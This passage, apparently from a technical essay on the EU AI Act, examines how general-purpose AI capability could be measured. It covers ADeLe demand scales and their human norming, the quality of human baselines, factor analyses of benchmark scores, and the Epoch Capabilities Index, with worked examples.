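ability = 3 + (65 − 50) / (65 − 40) = 3.6.

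The model scores 3.6 but still fails 35% of items at level 3, so the score doesn't mean that it has mastered everything up to that level. If the score were based on 80% success instead of 50%, the same results would give about 2.25. The 50% convention comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and is not a judgement about how reliable a product should be.

In practice Zhou and colleagues fit a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic function, to the five success rates:

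success at level x = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m))).

Here m is the level at which the success rate is 50%, and k is how steeply the curve falls. For the imaginary model, a simple fit puts m between 3.5 and 3.6. Levels count equally in the fit, except that those with fewer than 100 items count less. Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point with zero success at level 20, because they assume that no model in their study could do anything that hard.

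The final ability score is the area under this curve from level 0 upwards. For a curve that starts near 100%, the area is almost exactly m, so the two definitions agree. They differ for weak models, whose curves can start much lower because the models fail even undemanding items. If the curve starts at 60%, the area is more than twice m. The usual description, "the level at which the model succeeds half the time", is therefore least accurate for small, unreliable models, which are the most likely to be near the lower boundary of "general-purpose".

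### What kind of scale this is

Measurement theory classifies scales by what one can do with their numbers. An ordinal scale only puts things in order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Zhou and colleagues say their demand scales are ratio scales, and want to be able to say that an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3.

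An item with no numbers in it requires no quantitative reasoning, which gives some support to a true zero. But meaningful ratios also require zero to be the right distance below level 1, and the way the same paper ties levels to human success makes this doubtful. Its simple rule is that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l. Its more formal rule requires that at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people contain someone who answers correctly. (The paper assigns the "highest" level that meets this condition, but "highest" must be an error for "lowest", since a larger group is always more likely to contain a correct answer.) The last column below shows the success rates that follow from the formal rule.

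| Level | Knowledge scales, roughly | Simple rule | Formal rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None needed | No possible value | 95% or more |
| 1 | Elementary school | Everyone | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | Middle school | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | High school | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 0.1% | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5+ | Graduate | 0.01% or less | Below 0.03% |

The two rules are consistent from level 2 upwards but not at the lowest levels, where a ratio scale needs its zero. Under the simple rule, everyone succeeds at level 1, so level 0 would require ten times as many successful people as there are people, which is impossible. Under the formal rule, nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, which makes it a convenient starting point but doesn't mean zero demand.

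On either rule the level is in effect a logarithm, because each step up means about ten times fewer people succeed. About a hundred times fewer people can do an item at level 4 than one at level 2, so it is not twice as hard in any ordinary sense. The zero of the scale is also a matter of choice, and the ratio between two levels depends on it. If the scale had started one level higher, levels 6 and 3 would be levels 5 and 2, and their ratio would be 2.5 instead of 2.

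On the logistic curve, the logarithm of a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) is k(m − x), which falls by the same amount with each added level of demand. Zhou and colleagues instead say that doubling the demand halves these log-odds, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which applies the same rubrics, repeats this. With k = 1 and m = 4, the log-odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, whereas halving would give 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the log-odds halved with each doubling, they would never reach 0, which is the 50% point, so no ability score could be read off the curve.

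The supplement by Zhou and colleagues mentions a long-running dispute about such scales, in which some researchers argue that stretching or squeezing the scale while keeping the order gives an equally valid model. The individual grades are clearly ordinal. If each level really meant ten times fewer people, the levels would form an interval scale, but Zhou and colleagues set them by a rule of thumb based partly on education statistics and did not test the items on people. It is reasonable to say that a model scoring 4.3 is ahead of one scoring 3.9 on the same dimension. However, averaging scores across dimensions assumes equal steps, and there is no good basis for calling one model twice as able as another.

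### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

Grading the items also shows what a benchmark requires before any model is tested on it. Zhou and colleagues looked for two faults in benchmarks. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its items don't cover a wide range of levels on the dimension it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if success also depends on other things.

Many of the 20 benchmarks had at least one of these faults. One set of civil service examination questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most other dimensions. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time have items of similar difficulty, so they can hardly distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. Most benchmarks barely test mind modelling or spatial reasoning. The mind-modelling curves are based on only about 300 items, and Zhou and colleagues advise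 caution about their finding that models with chain-of-thought do better on this dimension.

*KLEAR* (2026), a separate study of Korean benchmarks, used a simpler scheme and found a similar mismatch. It graded 7,340 questions on how much knowledge they need and how hard that knowledge is to apply to the case in the question. About 62% needed specialised professional knowledge, but for 61% the answer was just the fact or rule itself. Nearly 40% of all the questions needed specialised knowledge but only tested recall of it. A high score on such tests is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but weak evidence that it can use it.

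The 15 models ranged from OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to its reasoning model o1, which got 84%. Increasing a model's size seems to have diminishing returns, since nearly all the ability scores rose only slightly from the second-largest to the largest model in the Llama and DeepSeek families.

### How well the grades predict success

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard for language models, they should help predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues used random forests (combinations of many decision trees) to make this prediction from the 19 levels, and compared them with two predictors that work from the wording of the question. One used an embedding (a numerical summary of the words), and the other was a small Llama model trained for the task.

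The three tests differed in the predictor's training data. In the first, the data included other items from the same tasks. In the second, it included nothing from the task being tested, and in the third, nothing from the whole benchmark. The table gives the average AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect), weighted towards the more accurate models. The number in brackets is the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

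| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 demand grades | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks the grades did as well as the trained Llama model. Training took about four seconds on a laptop chip with the grades, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The grades did better on new material, which is the more relevant case for a regulator. The 0.747 is still a clear drop, and most of it comes from the reasoning models. GPT-4o's figure only fell from 0.882 to 0.826, but o1's fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard items and uneven coverage of the possible combinations of demands. Both explanations are plausible,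 but they haven't shown that adding items would fix the problem.

A much simpler method does surprisingly well. For the supplement, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and used only that rating to predict success. It reached 0.729 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks. The 19 grades are clearly better on new tasks, but lead by only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating was slightly better. A predictor using just six of the 19 dimensions reached 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the full set.

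A regulator would use a model's ability scores, but the random forest doesn't. It learns directly from the model's successes and failures, so its accuracy supports the demand grades but is little evidence for the ability profile. The simple formula from the comparison with Bloom's taxonomy is a better test of the profile. For each dimension, it subtracts the demand from the ability score and converts the difference to a probability with the logistic function. An ability of 3.6 gives a probability of 0.83 against a demand of 2 and 0.20 against a demand of 5. The formula then combines the 18 probabilities and the chance of a lucky guess in a type of average that gives extra weight to low values, because one serious weakness is often enough to cause failure.

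The formula's AUROC of 0.757 is only slightly above the 0.729 from the single difficulty rating. Its calibration error was 0.106, so its predicted success rates were off by about 11 percentage points on average. Zhou and colleagues present the formula as a basic illustration, and a better one may well exist. But for now, the evidence for ability profiles as predictors is considerably weaker than the evidence for the demand grades.

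### Objections to the method

The most obvious worry is that a language model grades the items used to test language models. GPT-4o graded the items, judged their quality, served as one of the two markers and was itself tested. It was also the most predictable of the 15 models, which looks suspicious. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with other models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, agreement with the human consensus fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, predictions were about as good, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Even the small Llama-3.1-8B produced usable grades, with an agreement of 0.74. They also found almost no overall correlation between GPT-4o's disagreements with the humans and its own wrong answers.

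That is a good reply to the charge that GPT-4o favours itself, but it is less convincing against errors that all language models share because they learn from similar text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared five automated judges with human ratings of 258 essays, gives some reason for concern. On grammar, the judges gave the same level as the human label in 0.4% to 19% of cases, compared with 50% for the human reference. One judge's levels were on average 0.6 to 1.8 below the human labels, depending on the trait. The problem may be smaller for ADeLe, because it involves judging what a question demands rather than how good an essay is, and its rubrics have example items for each level. But a consistent shift of this size would be serious for a legal threshold, so a check by raters who did not help write the rubrics would be worthwhile.

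The shortage of hard items is a more immediate problem. A strong model may still succeed more than half the time at level 5, so its score has to be extrapolated beyond the data. Suppose a model's success rates at the five levels are 98, 96, 94, 90 and 85%. A simple logistic fit gives it an ability of about 8.2, three levels above any item it has attempted. If its success rate at level 5 were 88%, the score would be about 8.9. Such scores are far too sensitive to small changes in success rate to support a decision about which models are at the frontier.

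Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for the hardest items. It would split today's 5+ grade into levels 5 to 10+ and leave the lower levels unchanged, so old scores would stay comparable with new ones. But the simple rule linking levels to human success would then imply that one person in a billion could solve a level 10 item, which nobody could check by testing people.

The tested models are also old. The study used the December 2024 version of o1, and several generations of stronger models have followed. Because the demand grades don't depend on any group of models, anyone can run a newer model on the same items and compare its scores with the old ones. A reduced set of 6,179 items gives nearly the same profiles. The method is therefore still current, but the findings about prediction may be out of date. Prediction was weakest for reasoning models, and a model that improves on o1's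 84% will have few failures to estimate from.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what a model can do to its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. One of ADeLe's secondary authors, who warns readers of a likely bias, considers this extension especially promising for AI safety in the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*. Propensities would require a different kind of scale. More reasoning ability always means a higher score, but a model can be too cautious or not cautious enough, so the level at which it succeeds half the time would no longer be a suitable summary.

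## Anchoring the scales to human performance

An ability score of 3.6 does not by itself show whether a model is competent. The Act says that a general-purpose model performs its tasks "competently", so a regulator has to decide where on the scale competence begins. Burden and colleagues suggest human norming, in which testers would give the same items to a sample of people and define each demand level by the share who succeed.

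### Why averages don't supply a yardstick

The meaning of average benchmark accuracy, the obvious alternative, depends on the questions. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 60% means that it could answer 20% of the questions on a true-or-false test, but 47% on a test with four options. An average also doesn't show how difficult the questions were or how much a given gain matters.

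Comparing a model with the average person is of limited use because it leaves out how widely people's scores vary. Burden and colleagues imagine two benchmarks on which the human average is 50%. On the first, everyone scores 50%, and on the second, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that reaches 75% of the human average scores 37.5% on both. It does worse than everyone on the first benchmark but better than three people in eight on the second.

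Sorting the items by how many people solve them avoids some of these problems. Burden and colleagues try this with existing data, dividing items into four groups by human success rate. They can then pool a model's results on tasks as different as addition and anagrams.

### What a level would mean

Under one proposal for ADeLe, about one person in 10^l would succeed on a level l item. One person in 1,000 could therefore solve a level 3 item, compared with one in 100 under the simple rule of Zhou and colleagues. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Peter Romero and colleagues use a value in between for that level, about one in 316.

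How the scales are anchored to human performance affects what a threshold would require. Burden and colleagues find that a threshold of 4.0 on the existing scale fits regulators' expectations of "competent" performance well. Under their own convention, only one person in 10,000 can solve a level 4 item, which is a very demanding standard for competence. They also give a human-normed score of 50% as an example threshold. If that refers to items that half of people can solve, it corresponds to level 0.3. The two thresholds can't both describe ordinary competence on one scale, and until someone norms ADeLe properly, it remains unestablished what level of human performance 4.0 represents.

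Other designers make weaker claims. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) built similar scales from 0 to 5, using a rough idea of how many people have each capability to guide the levels. Most adults would meet level 1 and only a small minority would meet level 5, but the researchers attach no ratio to the steps between levels.

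### How many people the tests would need

The following numbers assume the one-in-10^l convention and a random sample of people who answer a single item without guessing.

| Level | Share who succeed | Expected successes per 100 people | People needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 | About 3,000 |
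| 4 | 0.01% | 0.01 | About 30,000 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.001 | About 300,000 |

At level 5, testers should expect one success per 100,000 people. Testing 300,000 people on the item for five minutes each would take 25,000 person-hours, and a single success would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

Burden and colleagues think that dozens of responses per item would be enough at the lower levels, with a few hundred items per domain. That seems right for level 1. But at level 2, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 people will solve a given item. Pooling 50 responses to each of 100 such items should give about 50 correct answers, which would be enough to check the level as a whole but not to find the individual items that GPT-4o graded wrongly.

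Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because people can guess. If 1% of people know the answer to a four-option question and the rest guess, the expected success rate is 25.75%, barely above the 25% expected from luck alone. Testers would need roughly 13,000 people to distinguish the two with reasonable confidence. Human norming at the upper levels needs open-ended questions, because no affordable sample would be large enough to correct for guessing precisely enough.

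### Ways to avoid the huge samples

Burden and colleagues accept that testers can't norm the top of the scale directly, and propose three ways to get by with fewer people.

Testers could measure human success at the middle levels, fit a curve and extrapolate to the higher levels. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. Small measurement errors also grow quickly under extrapolation. For example, if 10% of people succeed at level 1 and 1% at level 2, a logistic curve through these points predicts one success in about 130,000 people at level 5. If the level 2 rate were 2%, the prediction would be one in about 8,000. In a sample of 300 people, level 2 rates of 1% and 2% correspond to only three and six correct answers. A smooth curve is also questionable for the knowledge scales, because people who have never studied a subject may have almost no chance on its advanced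 questions.

A language model could instead pick the items it rates hardest, so that human experts only need to attempt a few. This works if the model's difficulty ratings match people's. Burnell and colleagues warn that some tasks are easy for humans and hard for AI systems. The reverse error is harder to detect, because an item that people find very hard but the model rates as easy would never reach the experts.

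The remaining option is to recruit people who are likely to succeed. Their answers can confirm that somebody is able to solve an item, but their success rate alone is not enough to work out the rate for the whole population. Suppose that 40% of physicists solve an item and that one person in 10,000 is a physicist. If nobody else can solve it, the population rate is one in 25,000, or level 4.4. If one in 1,000 of everyone else can also solve it, the item is at about level 3. The physicists' results are the same in both cases, so testers would still have to find out how often non-experts succeed.

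Extrapolation and expert judgement may be acceptable for research, but they are a weak basis for a legal threshold at level 4, where errors of a whole level are quite possible.

### A first attempt at norming ADeLe

Romero and colleagues have tried to norm the scales using existing human results from two international school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), two sets of reasoning tests and a benchmark that 189 residents of the US and UK had taken. They graded the items with ADeLe's rubrics. Then they gave language models each item, its success rate and a description of the people tested, and asked them to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed. In one example, the model has to convert a 19% success rate among 15-year-olds on a question about walking speed into a rate for the world's population.

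Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers could check this method only indirectly. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used unchanged. On TIMSS, their errors were 12 to 16 points, compared with 12.9 for the unchanged rate, and their predictions correlated less well with the true rates. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group of countries including the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 in another group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

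Romero and colleagues then used the estimates to calculate how much the human success rate falls with each additional level. If the convention were right, it would fall tenfold at every step on every scale. The last column of the table extends their figures over the four steps from level 1 to level 5.

| Dimension | Fall per level | Fall from level 1 to level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convention | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |
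| Volume | 32-fold | About 1,000,000-fold |
| Attention and scan | 17-fold | About 87,000-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7-fold | About 2,000-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1-fold | About 670-fold |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2-fold | About 100-fold |
| Atypicality | 3.0-fold | About 80-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7-fold | About 9-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6-fold | About 7-fold |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3-fold | About 2.5-fold |

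On these figures, level 4 in comprehension and level 4 in attention refer to very different shares of the population, so averaging them mixes different units. Romero and colleagues consider metacognition and knowledge well calibrated, which is generous because both are far from 10,000-fold. For mind modelling, estimated human success even rose with the level, which they attribute to a shortage of harder items.

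The exact values are not very reliable. Most of the items come from tests for schoolchildren or the general public, which contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer. Many items are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses keep success rates from falling very far, which may explain some of the flattest scales. The study provides stronger evidence against using a single tenfold step than for the particular numbers that would replace it.

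### Which people to compare with

The choice of reference population can change whether a model counts as competent. Suppose one adult in 100 has a science degree, and a tenth of science graduates, but nobody else, can solve a certain kind of item. One adult in 1,000 can then solve it, so the item is at level 3 for the general public but level 1 for science graduates. A model that solves half of such items scores 3 on the public scale and 1 on the graduate scale. With a threshold of 2, it is competent compared with the public but not compared with the graduates.

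A regulator can't correct for this by subtracting two levels everywhere, because the size of the change depends on the item. Graduates and the public may do about equally well on an everyday comprehension item, so its level would hardly change. Choosing a different population therefore changes the shape of a model's profile, including which domain looks weakest.

Burden and colleagues suggest that educated participants may suit tests of complex scientific reasoning, while a broader sample may suit tests of language comprehension. They also propose giving different groups some of the same items so that testers can put the groups on one scale. Romero and colleagues want to use the whole world's population, but point out that including babies and people with cognitive decline makes "human level" easier for an AI to reach. Burnell and colleagues choose a representative sample of adults with at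 least an upper secondary education, because many real tasks need knowledge people learn at school. This seems the closest of the three to what "competently" ordinarily means, although an EU regulator would probably want to sample EU adults.

Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of this sample that a system outperforms on each of their ten faculties. They think a system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings. Few people would meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one person in 11 would qualify.

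### The quality of existing baselines

Regulators might hope to reuse the human results that benchmark designers have already published. Burden and colleagues doubt that this will work, since many data sets have no human baseline or don't report results for individual items. A 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which Romero and colleagues cite, found that small or convenient samples were common, that people and models often took different sets of questions, and that researchers left out the uncertainty. (Wei is also one of Romero's co-authors.)

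Some human baselines are assumed rather than measured. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts human and AI performance on several benchmarks, and it sets human performance at 100% for office tasks and household robotics because people routinely do such tasks. On a set of medical cases, it compares AI with generalist physicians who had no access to search. Specialists, or the same physicians with a search engine, might well have done better.

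More careful studies are usually small. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave people and AI systems the same time and computing budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a reasonable way to set a high baseline, but the result depends on how many people attempt each task. With two equally able experts and normally distributed results, the better attempt is on average more than half a standard deviation above a typical expert's result.

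Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should describe how they recruited the human sample and how its test differed from the model's. If the human score they report is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's, they should justify that choice. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found that they differed noticeably from it. For a regulator, a modest baseline with full documentation would be more useful than an impressive one with unidentified participants.

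### When models outperform nearly everyone

OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Romero and colleagues put the average for experts in the relevant fields at about 70%. Once models do better than everyone in the human sample, the sample can't be used to rank them. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best person tested, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum score is hard to quantify.

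*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that human baselines may be useful early on but restrict evaluation to human tasks and limits. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. This is a sensible concern for researchers who want to build superhuman systems. It matters less for general-purpose status, because the models that are hard to classify are the weak ones, and people can still do the test items that distinguish them. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, so a regulator doesn't need a human norm at the frontier.

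The law doesn't appear to require a human baseline for general-purpose status. Neither Article 3(63) nor the parts of Recitals 97 to 99 that Burden and colleagues quote mention human performance. Burden and colleagues consider using a population of AI models as the baseline, but expect this to classify models less accurately. A regulator could also define competence by what the task requires. A driving test does this by requiring candidates to drive safely, and the standard stays the same whether 40% or 80% of them pass. ADeLe's rubrics already describe each level this way.

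Task-based standards aren't comparable across domains. The rubrics don't show whether level 3 in logic is as demanding as level 3 in comprehension, and human success rates are one of the few ways to check. A regulator could therefore write the standard in terms of tasks and use human data to see whether it is similarly strict in each domain. If "competently" means roughly what a tenth or more of educated adults can do, a few hundred participants per domain would be enough, provided the items are open-ended. If it means level 4 under the one-in-10^l convention, no realistic human sample could confirm that the threshold is set correctly.

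## How many dimensions AI capability has

Separate scales for each ability are expensive to build and even harder to norm, so they are worth building only if models' scores on them diverge. If a model that beats another in mathematics also beats it in reading, coding and law by a similar margin, a regulator could use one number and lose little information. Otherwise, one number can hide a serious weakness or a dangerous strength. To find out whether scores diverge, researchers have analyzed tables of benchmark results with principal component analysis and a related statistical method, factor analysis, which psychologists used to build Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

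### Components, factors and variance

Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a coding test. The scores are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Average | Maths minus coding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.6 (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. Here the two tests vary equally, so they get equal weights and the first component amounts to the average. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, and here it is the difference between the two scores. With real benchmarks, researchers usually rescale the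 scores first so that a benchmark with a wide spread doesn't dominate.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The maths scores lie 30, 10, 10 and 30 points from their mean of 50, so their variance is (900 + 100 + 100 + 900) / 4 = 500. Coding has the same variance. Someone who knew only the averages would guess 30 on both tests for A and B, and 70 on both for C and D. Those guesses have a variance of 400 on each test, so the first component explains 400/500, or 80%, of the variance, and the second explains the other 20%.

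A share of 80% can still leave out large differences. A and B have the same average, although A is twice as good at coding as at maths and B is twice as good at maths as at coding.

The share is also closely tied to the correlations. If n benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, then

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

The first principal component explains 80% of the variance in two tests with a correlation of 0.6, and 63% in twelve tests with the same pairwise correlation. A large first component therefore mostly reflects strong correlations between the benchmarks and isn't evidence beyond them.

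Factor analysis assumes that each score is the combined effect of a few hidden abilities, called factors, and a part specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. Some researchers report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes the benchmark-specific parts, so these percentages are not comparable with a component's share of total variance.

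Researchers also need a rule for how many components or factors to keep. Under the Kaiser criterion, they keep a component only if it has more variance than a single benchmark. Under parallel analysis, they keep it only if it is larger than what random numbers in a table of the same size would produce. In the example, the second component has 0.4 times the variance of a single benchmark, so researchers using the Kaiser criterion would drop it and conclude that there is one dimension.

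### The studies of 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models were released between 2020 and early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance in scores: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability.

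Twenty-nine models is a small sample for analysing 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second analysis with Bayesian methods found much the same three groups of tasks. Two closely related OpenAI models also account for more than three quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored above 1.04. Without these two models, the result might have been quite different.

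*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample. It started with results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 between human cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

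Ilić and Gignac had expected four abilities below the general factor, but a model with four produced no usable solution and a single-factor model fitted badly. They settled on a general factor, a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of tests. Nine of the 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this narrow selection may have inflated the general factor somewhat.

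The most influential result for regulation comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which applies principal component analysis to 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models built to the same recipe at different sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores on eight benchmarks, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all eight scores, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third emphasises mainly programming. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) bases a legal test on this kind of first component.

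Three components out of eight would explain at least 37.5% of the variance even if the benchmarks were unrelated, which makes the 97% less striking. Ruan and colleagues also warn that such an analysis depends heavily on the models and benchmarks chosen. Their sample included models trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder, which probably helped programming show up as a separate component.

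### Models of 2025 and 2026

All of those models are now obsolete, and very few developers at the time trained models to reason at length before answering. Later analyses still find one large dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. Based on parallel analysis, it kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. The paper attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

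*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the same company's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Ninety-six configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula above gives for the average correlation of 0.79. The second explained 0.91 benchmarks' worth of variance, less than the 1.57 that random data could produce, so it failed parallel analysis.

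Smaller samples give less stable results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that only one component passed the Kaiser criterion for 19 models on five benchmarks. But in a wider set of tests, the coding test HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.04. Coding and difficult general knowledge could be nearly independent, but correlations in that set could be based on as few as five models, so the result could also be chance.

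The number of factors depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep, as well as on the data. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser criterion and a threshold for total variance explained. This needn't conflict with the single-factor results, because 44 benchmarks leave more room for small groups of similar tests to form factors, and the first factor can still be much larger than the rest.

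Zhu also tried a test that doesn't require counting factors. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional work and multi-step tool use, the plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall. So a second dimension can be too weak to count as a factor and still carry some information.

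The first of Zhu's three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance but, on its own, for only 11% of the variance in the hidden scores, far less than the plain average did. This is probably because of rotation, a step that spreads general ability across several correlated factors to make them easier to interpret. A regulator who wants a general score should be wary of anything described only as "the first factor".

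### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, and nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which works around the missing scores by estimating model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale.

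Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a full table. Their formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. They estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 should therefore score about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%.

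A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. We can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark through other models that link them. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding. The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

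The curve resembles the one used for ADeLe's ability scores, but its difficulty values come from the models' own results, so adding models or benchmarks can change the existing estimates.

The single number predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things. They assumed a single number for simplicity, and say that this assumption "is of course not the case".

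A component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large component and a second of borderline size. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, a combination typical of Claude models.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark in half would roughly double its weight. Some benchmarks are also trivial for people but hard for models, so a single difficulty scale does not work for both. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this problem by extending the model behind the index to four skill axes.

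The distances between scores also need caution, because they depend on the modelling assumptions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A legal threshold depends only on the order of the models, but a rule such as "within five points of the best model" would depend on the distances.

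### Whether correlated scores mean one ability

According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This is decent evidence of a common ranking, but several separate abilities could produce the same pattern.

Suppose that mathematics and vocabulary are unrelated abilities, and that training a larger model improves both. Here are eight more invented models.

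| Group | Maths and vocabulary scores of the four models |
| --- | --- |
| Small models | (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20), (40, 40) |
| Large models | (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60), (80, 80) |

Among the small models, the correlation between maths and vocabulary scores is exactly zero, and the first component explains 50% of the variance, the minimum for two tests. The same is true among the large models. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.8 and the first component explains 90%. A researcher who samples only large models will therefore find two dimensions instead of the one that appears across all sizes.

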